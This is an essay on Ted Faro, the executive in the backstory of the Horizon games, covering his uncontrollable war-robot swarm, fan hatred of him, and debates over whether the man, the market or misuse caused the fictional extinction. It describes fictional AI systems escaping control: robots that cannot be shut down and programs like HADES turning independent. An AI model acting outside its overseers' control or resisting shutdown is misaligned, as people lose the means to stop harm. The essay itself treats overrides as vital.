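# Ted Faro of the Horizon games as a byword for reckless AI builders

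## What Ted Faro does in the Horizon games

Ted Faro is a fictional technology executive whose war robots wipe out life on Earth in the backstory of two video games, *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017) and *Horizon Forbidden West* (2022). The Dutch studio Guerrilla Games developed both, and Sony published them. Players curse him with the catchphrase "Fuck Ted Faro", and his name has become shorthand for a reckless AI builder.

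The games take place in the 31st century, in what used to be the western United States. People live in tribes, hunt with bows and spears, and share the land with large animal-shaped machines whose origin they no longer know. The player controls Aloy, a young hunter and an outcast from birth, who tries to find out who her mother was and ends up investigating how the world ended. She learns about the past almost entirely from audio logs, holograms and text files that she finds in ruins and plays through an augmented-reality earpiece. A critic at Kotaku Australia ranked the audio logs among the year's best background storytelling.

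The largest find comes in a mission set in the wreck of Faro's corporate headquarters. According to Garripoli and Garvin's game guide *Makers End*, the player climbs a series of elevator shafts to an executive conference room, where a data store holds three holograms from 31 October to 3 November 2064. Together, the holograms explain what happened to the old world. The story arrives in fragments, so retellings disagree in places. The best sources for checking them are Sony's official summary, PlayStation's *Horizon Zero Dawn*, and the fan-run Horizon Wiki, whose editors transcribe the recordings and cite them in footnotes.

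### From green robots to weapons

The first game includes a short biography of Faro, which Horizon Wiki's *Bio* reproduces. Born in Salt Lake City on 24 December 2013, he studied business at the University of California, Los Angeles, for two years and dropped out in 2033 to found Faro Automated Solutions. The company struggled at first, then did well selling robot servants and bodyguards. It made its fortune in the 2040s, a decade people in the games call the Claw-back, by selling the machines that cleaned up a climate disaster. The official podcast of PlayStation.Blog (2021) covered the same history with Ben McCaw, lead writer of the first game and narrative director of the second.

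Elisabet Sobeck, a roboticist, designed those environmental robots. According to the dates in Horizon Wiki's *Timeline*, she joined the company in 2040 as a junior scientist and became its chief scientist two years later, at 22. Faro was not an engineer. According to Blizzard Watch's *A look back at Horizon Zero Dawn and Ted Faro* (2022), he had big ideas, hired people who could build them, and took the credit himself. The press called him "The Man who Saved the World", with some justification, as sea levels fell and refugees began to return to Singapore.

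In 2048 the company opened a military branch. Sobeck resigned in protest and founded a rival, Miriam Technologies, to keep making green robots. Faro responded with years of patent lawsuits. Sobeck won a Nobel Prize in 2053. By that year Faro's company dominated the world market for military robots, and he became the first trillionaire.

Faro's customers lived in a world that had largely stopped using human soldiers. The United Kingdom replaced its forces with machines in 2052, and the United States followed in 2055. Corporations also bought armies, and in December 2062 one corporation took the Bahamas from another in a war between robot armies. According to the Horizon Wiki chronology, Faro's company invited two known enemies, an agricultural combine and a coffee company, to the same meeting in July 2064 so that their quarrel would push both to bid for its contracts, but the meeting turned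 violent.

### The design of the Chariot line

Faro cared most about the Chariot line, a family of war robots in three models. The Scarab was fast and could repair other units. The Khopesh carried the heavy guns. The Horus was a ten-legged walking factory nearly 300 metres long, which Horizon Wiki's *Horus* calls the "queen" of its swarm. The Egyptian names fit the pun on Faro and pharaoh. Faro oversaw the design himself and sold the idea to his own programmers. Blizzard Watch thinks that, with Sobeck gone, nobody at the company dared to tell him no.

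Five choices in that design made the later disaster unstoppable, and each had an ordinary military reason behind it.

The robots could reproduce. Their software contained details of their own structure, which let them repair or rebuild one another, and the Horus had a manufacturing bay that built new Scarabs, Khopeshes and Horuses. A swarm therefore needed no outside factory, and it replaced its losses faster than an enemy could inflict them, until it outnumbered the enemy.

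An army that grows in the field also has to refuel there, and an opponent who cannot beat it can try to cut its supply lines. The company therefore fitted its robots with a patented converter, meant only for emergencies, that turned organic matter into fuel. According to Horizon Wiki, the smaller robots normally gathered plant and animal matter for themselves and fed it to the Horus.

Chariot robots could also seize enemy machines by taking control of their processors. This ability would have mattered little against human infantry, but it was almost enough by itself to win the war against robot armies, because any machine the other side deployed could join the swarm.

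Because the robots could hijack other machines, the company protected them from being hijacked themselves by locking their operating system with polyphasic entangled waveforms, a fictional form of quantum encryption. In a recording quoted by Horizon Wiki, General Aaron Herres, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, says that cracking one set of the robots' deactivation codes "would take half a century". Blizzard Watch's figure of hundreds of years is too high, since the codes are cracked some fifty to sixty years after the catastrophe, which fits the general's estimate.

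Faro's fifth choice was to order his programmers not to include an override, which would let a machine's makers regain control of it or shut it down. Engineers often build one in, and characters in the games also call it a back door. Leaving it out was probably a selling point, because an enemy might find a back door, and a government or company buying an army may not want its supplier to have access to it. When the robots stopped obeying, Faro told his engineers to take back control. They had to remind him that he had ruled out an override, and they could not install a software update either.

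PlayStation attributes the robots' disobedience to a glitch, without further explanation. The five features didn't cause it, but together they limited what anyone could do afterwards. Armies could destroy robots, but the Horuses built more. A fuel blockade was useless because the machines could run on crops and cattle. The swarm took over robots sent against it, and by the 2060s the large armies had little else to send. The remaining option was to shut the machines down by command, which required either the codes or a back door. A back door would have let Faro keep control despite the encryption, but there was none, so the encryption meant to keep enemies out locked out everyone, including his company.

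### Fifteen months

In the last quarter of 2064, a swarm owned by a corporation, the Hartz-Timor Energy Combine, stopped responding to orders, attacked the combine's staff and began to multiply. Faro called Sobeck, whom he had been suing since 2049, and offered to drop the lawsuits if she would talk to him in person, as Blizzard Watch (2022) recounts in a companion piece. They met on 31 October.

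The next day Sobeck told him that the swarm was acting on its own and growing exponentially. The emergency converter had become its normal source of fuel, because nothing else could supply so many machines, and it would consume the whole biosphere in about 15 months. According to Horizon Wiki, Faro begged for help and promised to do whatever she recommended, while Sobeck noted with disgust that he seemed more worried about the news getting out under his name. Two days later she used that worry as leverage. According to Push Square's *Horizon Zero Dawn full story recap*, she knew that he would not want to confess, and so forced the company to pay for her plan.

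Secondary accounts give different deadlines. Blizzard Watch's profile of Faro gives "less than 18 months", and one Horizon Wiki article gives 16 months at best. The wiki's chronology gives 15 months, a figure taken from the hologram of Sobeck's briefing. That figure fits the estimated dates that follow, in which people without shelter are dead by February 2066 and the larger land animals by March. Life in the sea lasts until about 2068.

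Fifteen months might not be enough time for the world's armies to respond, as a made-up example with figures that don't come from the games shows. Suppose that a swarm doubles in size every month. It grows by a factor of 1,024 in 10 months and 32,768 in 15. After two-thirds of the time, the swarm is still only about 3% of its final size, and half of its machines appear in the last month. An army that could match the swarm at month 10 would need 32 times as much force to match it at month 15.

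Starting from 100 robots, the same rule gives about 3.3 million. The fictional swarm would not have grown so regularly, since it lost machines in battle and captured others. But it also does most of its damage late. It reaches the west coast of the United States only in October 2065, eleven months after Sobeck's warning, and by November atmospheric oxygen has collapsed. By the end, thousands of Horuses and millions of smaller robots cover the planet. The games call the event the Faro Plague.

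### Project Zero Dawn and the loss of APOLLO

Sobeck's plan, Project Zero Dawn, assumed that life would die out and proposed to shut the swarm down afterwards, then use machines to restore the Earth. Her team built GAIA, an artificial intelligence with nine subordinate programs, most of them named after Greek or Roman gods. CDAMM's *Horizon Zero Dawn and Horizon Forbidden West*, an entry in a scholarly dictionary of apocalyptic movements, describes the programs' roles. MINERVA would find the deactivation codes by brute force, trying combinations until one worked, and broadcast them from transmission towers. The search could take decades because nobody would be left to save. AETHER and POSEIDON would then clean the air and the water. DEMETER, ARTEMIS and ELEUTHIA would bring back plants, animals and, from frozen embryos, human beings. HEPHAESTUS would manufacture the machines that did the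 physical work, which were the forerunners of the animal-shaped robots that Aloy hunts.

Another program, HADES, was meant to wipe out any failed biosphere so that GAIA could start over. A further program, APOLLO, held humanity's recorded knowledge and was meant to teach it to the new generation.

Zero Dawn needed more time than the swarm would allow, so Sobeck and General Herres devised Operation Enduring Victory, which sent soldiers and civilians across the world to fight a delaying action. They let the fighters believe that Zero Dawn was a secret weapon that would save them. Faro was not responsible for that deception, although his silence about the cause of the disaster gave them a convenient starting point.

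Faro stayed involved by funding the project. In June 2065 he and Sobeck argued over whether to install a kill switch in GAIA, the system that was to repair the damage. GAIA ended the argument by accepting the switch as a necessary safeguard. The Chariot robots had lacked this kind of control. Faro had also begun building Thebes, a bunker for himself under San Francisco, on 20 November 2064, less than three weeks after Sobeck told him that everyone would die.

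Sobeck died before her plan began. In January 2066 a hatch at GAIA Prime, the mountain complex that housed the system, failed to close properly. It left a gap of 10 millimetres where the design allowed less than 2, enough for the swarm to detect the energy leaking out. In the recording transcribed in Horizon Wiki's *Elisabet Sobeck Memorial*, the project's leaders, known as the Alphas, were still discussing whom to send when Sobeck appeared by hologram from outside. She had already repaired the seal, but the swarm was too close for her to come back in. She told them "GAIA's complete" and said goodbye.

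A few weeks later, on 2 February, Faro locked the Alphas out of their own system, erased APOLLO and killed everyone in the complex. Retellings differ on his motive. The wiki's chronology describes increasingly erratic behaviour, while CDAMM calls this his "final nihilistic period". In the game's recording of the scene, he gives the loftier reason that knowledge is a disease and the people of the future will be better off without it. The archive he destroyed was also the record of what he had done. A player can believe that he was sincere, covering his tracks, or both, and nothing in his earlier conduct makes a cover-up implausible.

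The rest of the system carried on without its makers. MINERVA had the codes by about 2116 to 2126 and switched the swarm off. HADES reset three unsuccessful biospheres between 2154 and 2168, as Sobeck's team had intended. In 2326 one of the underground nurseries ran out of food and released the people it had raised into the restored world, knowing nothing of what had come before. Seven centuries later, Aloy's tribe hunts with bows and worships the door of that bunker as a goddess. The extinction had many causes, including a software fault, but Faro alone deliberately caused the later loss of human knowledge. That loss was incomplete because Zero Dawn had traded a copy of APOLLO to Far Zenith, a group of billionaires who left Earth by starship, and the archive returns in the sequel.

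The later crisis over HADES, the main threat in the first game, is separate from the Faro Plague, though some accounts run the two together. CDAMM has HADES going rogue and destroying every version of the Earth that GAIA made. According to the official summary and the dated chronology, HADES worked as designed for centuries, until a signal from outside reached GAIA in 3020 and turned the subordinate programs into independent AIs. GAIA destroyed itself to keep HADES from using the terraforming system to end life again, and arranged for the birth of Aloy, a clone of Sobeck, to complete that task. *Forbidden West* traces the signal to Nemesis, an AI that came out of a failed experiment by Far Zenith. Faro had no part in this crisis, but his machines did, because HADES's fallback was to reawaken the buried Chariot robots and let them strip the planet a second time. Aloy stops HADES with an override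 recovered from the ruins of GAIA Prime.

### "Faro's Tomb"

In the first game Faro appears only as a voice and a hologram, and players had every reason to think he had been dead for a thousand years. The sequel shows otherwise in the mission "Faro's Tomb", which Kotaku's *Horizon Forbidden West Dev Dishes On The Game’s Biggest Twist* describes in detail. Aloy travels to the ruins of San Francisco and goes down into Thebes, Faro's home, with the Quen, a seafaring tribe whose leader is named Ceo. She is looking for an override code that will help her trap a part of the old restoration system, although Faro forbade overrides in his own robots.

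At the bottom of the bunker they find Faro alive in a sealed room. He had experimented on himself with gene therapy to prolong his life indefinitely. The player never sees the result. Ceo walks in, something roars, and Ceo runs out and orders his followers to burn whatever is in there, which they do off-screen.

The *Kotaku* writer had expected a fight because the room looked designed for one. McCaw told the site that he and the game's director both felt strongly that they should not show Faro. He said *Forbidden West* is "not a horror game" and that horror was outside the studio's usual range. He also said that no monster the studio could build would frighten players as much as the one they imagined behind the door. He compared the scene to the films of Jacques Tourneur, a director of low-budget horror who kept his creatures in the shadows, and contrasted that approach with "the cheesy Hollywood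 rubber suit".

McCaw imagines that Ceo saw "a massive cancerous growth". He also meant the image as a judgement on Faro, whom he called "sort of a cancer on humanity".

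## How "Fuck Ted Faro" spread and how it is used

Players of the Horizon games exchange the curse "Fuck Ted Faro" online. It is unclear who first posted it, on which forum, or whether it dates from the first game's release in 2017 or later. There is no reliable figure for how many players use it, and its spread to captioned pictures or merchandise is also hard to trace.

The hostility behind the phrase is easier to date than the phrase itself. Before *Forbidden West* came out in February 2022, Screen Rant collected Reddit users' self-described unpopular opinions about the first game. One user, elisabetfaden, thought that Faro was dead and "should stay dead". The site's writer replied that most players would find it satisfying to make him pay. This is only one writer's guess, but it suggests that wanting revenge on Faro was already the ordinary view. On 31 January 2022, Blizzard Watch called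 him "the real villain" of the game, ahead of HADES, the killer robots and Sylens, the secretive researcher who helps Aloy for his own reasons.

Fans have since laid out the case against him on TV Tropes, a fan-edited wiki that sorts characters by storytelling device. His page, *Theodor "Ted" Faro*, has about a hundred entries, including "Hate Sink", the wiki's label for a character meant to be hated.

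It is uncertain whether anyone at Guerrilla has used the catchphrase in public, but the studio's writers expressed the same feeling in the sequel. According to TV Tropes' notes on the game's dialogue, Aloy tells a restored copy of GAIA that she hates Ted Faro. GAIA, whose makers taught it to love all life on Earth, describes him as "pathologically narcissistic, impulsive, and unstable". Ben McCaw's "cancer" remark to Kotaku was at least as harsh, though he did not mention the catchphrase there.

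### Why players hate him more than the villains they fight

HADES threatens Aloy directly, and the player defeats it at the end of the first game. But HADES was doing its job until an outside signal set it loose, and Faro has no such excuse. The sequel makes this clearer, because the source of that signal did not yet exist when his robots went out of control. TV Tropes says he managed to destroy the world entirely on his own.

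Players also find out about him late. In the opening hours, the young Aloy explores a ruin where the word FARO appears on computers and consoles, but it means nothing to her or to the player. Blizzard Watch points out that players don't know his name for most of the game, although they see the results of his actions everywhere. They have spent many hours among the ruins before they can blame anyone.

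The player then learns from holograms in Faro's old headquarters that his robots caused the disaster, and hears him quibble about it, calling the machines "peacekeepers" and describing their ability to reproduce as controlled and limited. At this point, a player might still blame the swarm on greed and a software fault. Faro's funding of Project Zero Dawn looks like an attempt to make amends until the player learns that Sobeck had threatened to expose him. Finally, the player discovers that he deliberately erased APOLLO and killed the project's leaders.

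According to TV Tropes, Sobeck's team thought of Faro as a dim rich man whom they needed to keep happy and out of the way. Although he had refused to allow a back door in his weapons, he persuaded a man named Hank Shaw to build one into the system meant to repair the damage. This secret level of access, called Omega clearance, ranked above Sobeck's own. Faro used it to delete the archive and then to let the air out of the complex.

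In *Forbidden West*, Aloy finds records in Thebes, Faro's bunker, showing that he put control chips in the heads of the people who sheltered with him. When his spiritual adviser, a singer and others learned what he had done to Sobeck's colleagues, he killed them. His doctor, Narong Somptow, kept treating him out of fear for his own daughter, Kanya, until he and Kanya poisoned themselves. In a recording, Faro responds by complaining that they have left him alone. Aloy says "Same old Ted" and observes that he feels sorry for himself no matter who dies.

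The sequel also weakens Faro's best excuse. A player of *Zero Dawn* could believe that guilt had driven him mad and that he really thought knowledge was a curse. But according to a character profile in the second game, cited by TV Tropes, he erased APOLLO more to protect himself than to protect future people. The wiki's editors also summarise a Guerrilla podcast in which the makers explained that Faro had been looking for anyone who would absolve him, and found a guru willing to blame technology. He may still have believed what the guru told him.

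Players learn about Faro mostly through recordings. Game Rant notes that they get a detailed picture of his personality even though they rarely see him in person. This probably adds to the frustration, since players can't confront him in a recording and can only listen to him make excuses to people who are about to die.

Faro goes unpunished for a thousand years. At the end of the first game, his last known location is a private bunker that, according to one of Sobeck's colleagues, he had stocked with exotic animals and virtual women. Sylens has also found evidence that people of that era could preserve life by freezing, so players could not be sure that Faro was dead. In the sequel, a tribe called the Quen worships him as "the Renewer" and remembers Sobeck as "the Assistant", because they can read old records only up to the 2040s, when his company was cleaning up the climate.

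TV Tropes entries differ on whether Faro's death in "Faro's Tomb" brings him to justice. Some describe his mutation as a punishment worse than any his victims could have devised, while another says he never faces justice. The second view has some merit. A readout outside his chamber shows minimal brain activity, so little of his mind seems to remain by the time anyone who knows what he did reaches him, and the player does not get to kill him.

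### The case for Faro

A minority of fans defend Faro by arguing that, without the APOLLO archive, the new humans grew up with spears instead of the technology that ended the old world. Tribes such as the Carja and the Tenakth still committed atrocities, but their weapons were far less destructive than those of Far Zenith's billionaires, who had kept the old technology. When a copy of APOLLO returns at the end of *Forbidden West*, Aloy and her friends already know how the old world fell, so they may use the archive's knowledge more wisely than people who had never seen where it could lead. On this view, Faro's crime may help to save humanity, whatever he intended.

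The rest of the plan depended on APOLLO, and TV Tropes describes what happened when Faro removed it. The underground nurseries could teach children only to about kindergarten level. GAIA could not step in because its rules barred it from contact with people who had not reached a certain standard of education. Large animals stayed extinct because educated humans were supposed to supervise their return. The site's editors are amazed that anyone survived the first winter outside.

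The defence also wrongly compares Far Zenith's members, rich people of the old world who took their habits with them, to the children APOLLO was meant for, who had never lived in that world. Sobeck wanted APOLLO to teach those children about their predecessors' mistakes, including Faro's. Nobody in the story finds out how children taught this way would have behaved. Faro also deserves no credit for the archive's return, since he purged every copy on Earth and only Far Zenith's survived.

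His defenders have a stronger case with GAIA's kill switch. Sobeck compared it to holding a gun to a newborn, but Faro won that argument, and the override later helped Aloy stop HADES. His Omega clearance, which he created for himself and first used to commit murder, also turns out to be useful. HEPHAESTUS, the program that builds the machines, eventually locks out everyone with the Alphas' level of access, so Aloy needs Faro's higher clearance to capture it.

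### The AI-driven Aloy

In March 2025 fans used the story against Sony, which publishes it. An anonymous source had sent the technology site The Verge an internal PlayStation video in which Sharwin Raghoebardajal, a Sony developer, talked with an AI-driven prototype of Aloy that answered simple questions. The software transcribed his speech, used large language models to compose replies, and delivered them in a synthetic voice with an animated face. In *Sony's AI version of Aloy from Horizon Forbidden West has been leaked*, Cannon called the prototype "jittery" and "unsettling", and thought it had lost all of Aloy's personality.

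YouTube soon removed the video after a complaint from a copyright agent whose clients include PlayStation. The website Aftermath had illustrated its story with screenshots from the video. Luke Plunkett, a co-founder of the site, writes in *The Torment Nexus Is A Cautionary Tale* that an agency representing PlayStation filed a claim against the screenshots, and then another against the generic promotional image that replaced them.

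Fans found Sony's choice of Aloy absurd. One Reddit user wrote, "The entire game is a warning against this kind of nonsense," a comment GamesRadar used for the headline of *As Sony trots out an AI-powered Aloy, Horizon Zero Dawn fans revel*. A Twitter user joked that the main character of a hit game about not replacing humans with AI was now replacing the cast with AI.

GamesRadar and Plunkett both referred to the Torment Nexus, a joke that the comedy writer Alex Blechman posted on Twitter in November 2021. In it, a science fiction author says he invented the Torment Nexus as a cautionary tale, and a technology company then proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create The Torment Nexus*. People now use the name for any product that looks like a company's attempt to build something from dystopian fiction. Brad Andac, a character in the Horizon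 games who had worked for Faro, makes a similar complaint. In a recording quoted by TV Tropes, he marvels bitterly that people had been reading science fiction for 150 years and it "did nothing to swerve our species from the path of doom".

Taken literally, the comparison with Sony's prototype is loose. In Blechman's joke, the company builds the exact thing the novel warned against. Faro built weapons that could reproduce and that nobody could switch off, which are nothing like a game character that makes conversation, as the GamesRadar writer more or less conceded. GAIA, an AI that talks and has feelings, is one of the heroes of the series. Fans in the same discussions also disagreed about what the games warn against. One said the point was the misuse of AI, and another said it was that "billionaires are dumb".

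The criticism was stronger as a complaint about labor. Voice actors were then on strike against major game companies, seeking protection from AI copies of their voices and likenesses. Cannon focused on the labor issue rather than the irony, and accused Sony of apparently trying to replace Ashly Burch, who has played Aloy since the first game.

Burch answered a few days later in a TikTok video. She said Guerrilla had contacted her to say that the demo did not reflect anything in active development and had used none of her performance, including her voice and face. This counts against the simplest version of Cannon's accusation, although Burch was relaying the studio's own account. She was still worried, less about Guerrilla or her own career than about game performance as an art form. She imagined a similar video that did use an actor's voice, face or movement, and said that if the strike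 failed, that actor would have no recourse. She explained that the strikers wanted companies to ask for consent before making an AI version of a performer, pay fairly for it, and be open about how they used it.

### Real executives

Published comparisons between Faro and a particular executive are harder to find than the catchphrase's reputation might suggest. The fans whom GamesRadar quoted invoked the games as a whole, and none of them called anyone at Sony a Ted Faro. TV Tropes editors see traces of Mark Zuckerberg, Steve Jobs and Elon Musk in Faro's slick presentations and futurist manner, but do not accuse those men of behaving like him.

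After the sequel came out, the members of Far Zenith were the obvious targets for comparison. Kotaku Australia reported that players had posted videos with titles such as "This Dude is Basically Elon Musk", and that Giovanni Colantonio of Digital Trends had likened the group to Jeff Bezos and other billionaires. The comparison is easy to make because Far Zenith's members are very rich people who leave Earth by starship, and Musk and Bezos both own rocket companies. McCaw said the writers had not intended the comparison.

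The clearest case involving Faro himself is *Main Character Syndrome*, an essay SuperJump published in early 2025, when Musk was leading DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort. The writer had played *Zero Dawn* in late 2017, when they admired Musk and were investing in his companies. Even then they saw a striking resemblance between Musk and Faro, but they dismissed the worry as paranoia, partly because Musk was warning the public about AI's dangers. By 2025 the writer had turned against Musk and called him "A true Ted Faro to the bone".

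The argument rests mostly on the careers of Faro and Musk. Both men won admiration for green technology, became the richest person in the world and grew close to government, and the writer thinks nobody was supervising either of them. The essay's title refers to treating other people as background characters in a video game, a habit the writer sees in both men. The comparison of their characters is at least arguable, but the comparison of their technologies is thin, because the essay's nearest equivalent to a Chariot robot is a robot dog with a rifle on its back, which the writer does not connect to Musk. The writer also likens Musk's belief that the world must move on from fossil fuels to Faro's decision to have his war machines run on living things, which is a badly strained parallel.

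Musk also differs from Faro in that he has publicly warned about AI, while Faro showed no sign of worrying about his robots until they stopped obeying him. The writer mentions Musk's warnings but gives them little weight, since by 2025 the main charge against him was about political power. The essay ends by calling on ordinary people to stand together against fascism. By then, it is using Faro's name for a kind of billionaire, and the insult hardly depends on his robots.

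## Whether the story blames the man, the market or the machines

People disagree about what the extinction in the Horizon games warns against. Some blame Faro personally. Several academics blame the economy that rewarded him. Some fans and the games' lead writer blame the way people used a technology that could also do good.

### Blaming Faro

The case for blaming Faro himself rests on how many of the fatal decisions were his, from the idea for the Chariot robots to the missing override. Blizzard Watch calls his villainy "mundane, venal" and says he mistook wealth for morality. On this view, his ignorance of engineering mattered as much as his greed. Without knowing how the robots worked, he would have struggled to see which of their features were dangerous in combination, and Sobeck was no longer there to tell him.

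Faro learned little from the disaster. According to BreezeWiki's *Ted Faro*, a fan-written biography, he pestered Sobeck's team for progress reports that were too technical for him, until she took over dealing with him to spare the others. Although money would soon be useless, he also objected to the cost of the site that sheltered a backup of GAIA, the only copy to survive his later deletions.

His vanity shows most clearly in his wish to control people. BreezeWiki quotes a recording about his bunker in which he says he wanted control "over every possible eventuality". The lawsuits, the Omega clearance and the chips in his guests' heads all fit that wish. The weapons are the major exception. He gave up control of them, which looks like a salesman's promise to his buyers that he had not thought through.

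The fan whom GamesRadar quoted applied this reading to billionaires in general, calling them "dumb". If they do make decisions like Faro's, his character can't be the whole explanation, because something gives such people the power to act on their mistakes.

### Blaming the market

Megan Condis, in *Sorry, Wrong Apocalypse* (2020), makes the most detailed case against the market. She begins with ecomodernism, the view that people can leave more room for nature by using new technology to farm, produce energy and build more intensively. Its critics reply that an economy based on growth caused the environmental damage, so technology that leaves this economy in place won't fix it. Condis takes the term "techno-fix" from one of these critics, Michael Huesemann, who thinks policymakers like technical solutions because these let them avoid hard or controversial problems, which are often cultural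 and political.

Condis then argues that if a society values an invention only once it makes a profit, companies will rework even one that saved the planet until it makes money. She also cites the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to consume more of it, sometimes enough to wipe out the saving.

Sobeck's green robots dealt with pollution, lost habitats and a warming atmosphere, which Condis regards as symptoms of an economy that exploited the environment for profit. She reads the game as suggesting that, because nobody changed that economy, it was "inevitable" that Sobeck's inventions would be used for profit at the expense of peace and of life itself.

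Much of the backstory supports blaming the market. In advertising quoted by Villains Wiki, Faro's company promises "for every problem of life, a smart solution". By 2049 its environmental work had made it worth more than $23 trillion, and it was already moving into weapons. By 2055 it had contracts with 353 countries, international bodies and corporations, and held 61% of the market for military robots. According to BreezeWiki, the company habitually stirred up quarrels between customers, as it did at the meeting of July 2064.

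"Inevitable" still goes too far. Sobeck's own company prospered by making green robots in the same economy, and the profit motive did not turn her into an arms dealer. Condis could answer that one principled company changes little when a rival can earn more from war, and Faro's sales support that answer. But this shows only that someone was likely to sell such weapons, not that any useful invention must become a weapon.

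Frank Bosman and Archibald van Wieringen, who wrote the CDAMM entry on the games, also consider capitalism the first game's main target. They see the Chariot robots as a reflection of humanity, as colonial invaders who take everything until nothing and nobody is left.

The Marxist video essay *Beyond the Horizon of Perpetual Growth* takes the comparison further by likening the swarm to capital, because both multiply without limit. In Marx's account, competition forces companies to keep expanding, and their surplus comes from human labour. The essay compares the biomass that the robots burn to that labour, and their ever-changing software to an economy that governments may be unable to regulate. The comparison works for growth but much less well for labour. An employer needs workers to come back the next day, while the swarm destroys its own fuel supply, much as overfishing does.

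### Whether the combat and the villain get in the way

Condis admires the plot but thinks the fighting weakens it. She borrows the idea of "slow violence" from the scholar Rob Nixon, who uses it for environmental harm, such as climate change, that builds up gradually and out of sight, so that people rarely see it as violence. But in *Horizon Zero Dawn*, climate change belongs to the distant past, and the player spends the game shooting at robots. Condis remembers listening to a scientist's last recordings when a group of enemies attacked and drowned them out. She argues that an action game needs opponents that are fun to fight, so killer robots take the place of the economic incentives that brought down the old world. As an alternative, she recommends *Heaven's Vault* (2019), in which an archaeologist translates a lost language to find out why a region of space is running dry.

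Andrei Nae, in *Beyond Cultural Identity* (2020), objects to what the game rewards. He agrees that the plot strongly criticizes corporate power, deregulation and automation. But players win like entrepreneurs, by spotting opportunities and by collecting and managing natural resources, and under the game's rules nothing Aloy takes damages the environment. Nae thinks the plot's open criticism of capitalism makes matters worse by distracting from the capitalist principles behind the gameplay. Bosman and van Wieringen agree that Aloy ends up on the "same capitalist treadmill" that led to the first apocalypse.

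Ian Faith's *Technology Worship, Media Archaeology, and Zombie Media in Horizon Zero Dawn* partly answers Nae. Faith observes that the tribes use every part of the machines they hunt, for armour, jewellery and even money, and he considers them far more careful consumers than people today. Scavenging to survive also differs from running a business, and Nae's description would fit many games in which players collect things. Nae's narrower point holds, though, because Aloy can take whatever she wants from the land without harming it.

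A worry similar to the ones Condis and Nae raise applies to Faro, though neither is complaining about him. Players who can blame one man have less reason to ask who bought his robots. Ben McCaw's description of Faro as a cancer on humanity encourages this, since it suggests that the rest of humanity was healthy, whereas Condis finds the fault in the society.

However, having a villain has some value. Nixon complains that slow disasters "star nobody" and so fail to hold the public's attention, but this one stars Faro. Some players also extend the blame beyond him, as the fan who blamed billionaires did.

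Faro probably weakens the story's case against the market, mainly because commercial pressure doesn't explain his cruellest acts. When he erased APOLLO and killed Sobeck's colleagues, he had no customers or competitors left and no money to make. Players who discover these acts late in the game may then imagine the same malice behind the Chariot line, though ambition and carelessness were enough to produce it.

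### Blaming misuse

Another fan quoted by GamesRadar blamed the misuse of AI, not AI itself. GAIA's restoration of life is the best evidence for that view. McCaw takes a similar view of technology in general. In Gizmodo's *Writing Horizon Forbidden West Was a Robot Dinosaur-Sized Task*, he calls it "a kind of double-bladed sword" that can destroy life or help it grow again.

The destructive and restorative technologies may even be the same piece of engineering. In *FAS Holograms*, Twinfinite notes that Faro's factory robot, the Horus, resembles the Cauldrons, the underground plants that build the machines of Aloy's time. The site concludes from this resemblance that GAIA's makers reused the military technology, but the resemblance could also come from a common ancestor in Sobeck's green robots. Either way, machines that build machines first end life on Earth and then restore it. Lauren Woolbright's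 *Ecofeminism and Gaia Theory in Horizon Zero Dawn* (2018) finds the same ambivalence in the game as a whole, which sets nature against technology while showing the two as "deeply intertwined".

"Misuse" is an awkward word for the Faro Plague, though. People usually misuse a tool by making it do something harmful, but the swarm did its harm after it had stopped doing what anyone wanted, including the company that owned it. Blaming misuse only works if the word also covers building a machine that nobody can stop.

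The crisis over HADES shows that good intentions did not keep GAIA safe either. Faith calls the game a parable about the threat of automation and artificial intelligence, but finds it hard to see HADES as evil because it is doing what its makers programmed it to do. HADES does follow its programmed purpose, but its makers never meant it to destroy a healthy biosphere, and Aloy needed an override to stop it. The plot therefore supports a more demanding version of this reading, in which people need a reliable way to stop even a machine built for a good purpose.

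### What the writers seem to have intended

The names are the clearest sign of design. In the Book of Exodus, Pharaoh refuses to free the Israelites from slavery, God sends plagues on Egypt, and Pharaoh's chariots are lost in the sea while chasing the Israelites. The games have a Faro, a Chariot line and a Faro Plague. The scholar Rebekah Dyer drew the comparison with the ten plagues in 2021. Egypt's army, like Faro's customers, was destroyed by its best weapon. Bosman and van Wieringen, who build on Dyer's work, point out that chariots gave Egypt its military advantage but destroyed its army when the wheels jammed and the heavy vehicles sank into the mud of the seabed.

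Bosman and van Wieringen also find an economic meaning in the Bible story. In Genesis, Joseph stores grain for Pharaoh and sells it during a famine. When the Egyptians run out of money, they pay with their goods and land, until Pharaoh owns the whole country. The two scholars link this to debt slavery and then to a recording by Jackson Frye, a Zero Dawn scientist who has taken a lethal drug and is trying to say the Hail Mary. He asks for prayers "at the hour of our debt, I mean, death". They treat the slip as a deliberate reference to debts inherited from earlier generations, because they think nothing in a video game is there by chance. A writer certainly scripted the slip, but perhaps only to show that the drug was working.

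The wordplay on Faro and Pharaoh supports more than one view of who is to blame. In Exodus, one stubborn ruler brings ruin on a whole country, which suits readers who blame Faro, while the lost chariots suit those who blame the arms trade. The parallel also fails on an important point, because God sends the plagues to punish Pharaoh, while Faro built the machines that caused his disaster.

McCaw has been more explicit about the billionaires of Far Zenith. He told Kotaku that the group was not based on any real people "except as a phenomenon", meaning people who control overwhelming resources and "seem mostly interested in that". He granted that private space travel had some noble aims, such as exploration and the search for renewable resources, but wondered whether self-preservation or the wish for another world to conquer also played a part.

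He was talking about Far Zenith, and it would be wrong to quote him as saying the same of Faro, whom he judged as an individual when he spoke to Kotaku. His remarks about Far Zenith do show that the writers were willing to treat extreme wealth as a social problem, which makes it harder to argue that they meant Faro as an isolated case.

### Where the readings divide

How much blame falls on Faro himself depends largely on whether a rival would have built the same weapons if he had not. The swarm captured some war robots that rivals had built, and the other companies together still held 39% of the market in 2055. Faro's strangest idea, fuelling military robots with biomass, was not unique to him either. Condis mentions a real 2009 press release in which two American companies, Cyclone Power Technologies and Robotic Technology Incorporated, assured the public that their planned military robot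 would run on twigs and grass clippings and would not eat human bodies.

But no rival in the games is known to have combined that kind of fuel with self-reproduction and a ban on overrides. Faro also didn't need the Chariot line to stay in business, since Blizzard Watch places its launch after he had become a trillionaire. Even if a Marxist would be right to say that the market leader has to keep growing, that does not explain why Faro had to grow in this particular way.

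The blame also depends on whether anyone could have stopped him. His company had more than 25,000 human employees, and his programmers knew the robots had no override because they had left it out. Sobeck cleared her conscience by resigning, but she also lost her influence. Faro was vain, and the threat of exposure that later made him pay for Zero Dawn might have worked before the robots went on sale, if anyone inside the company had been willing to make it.

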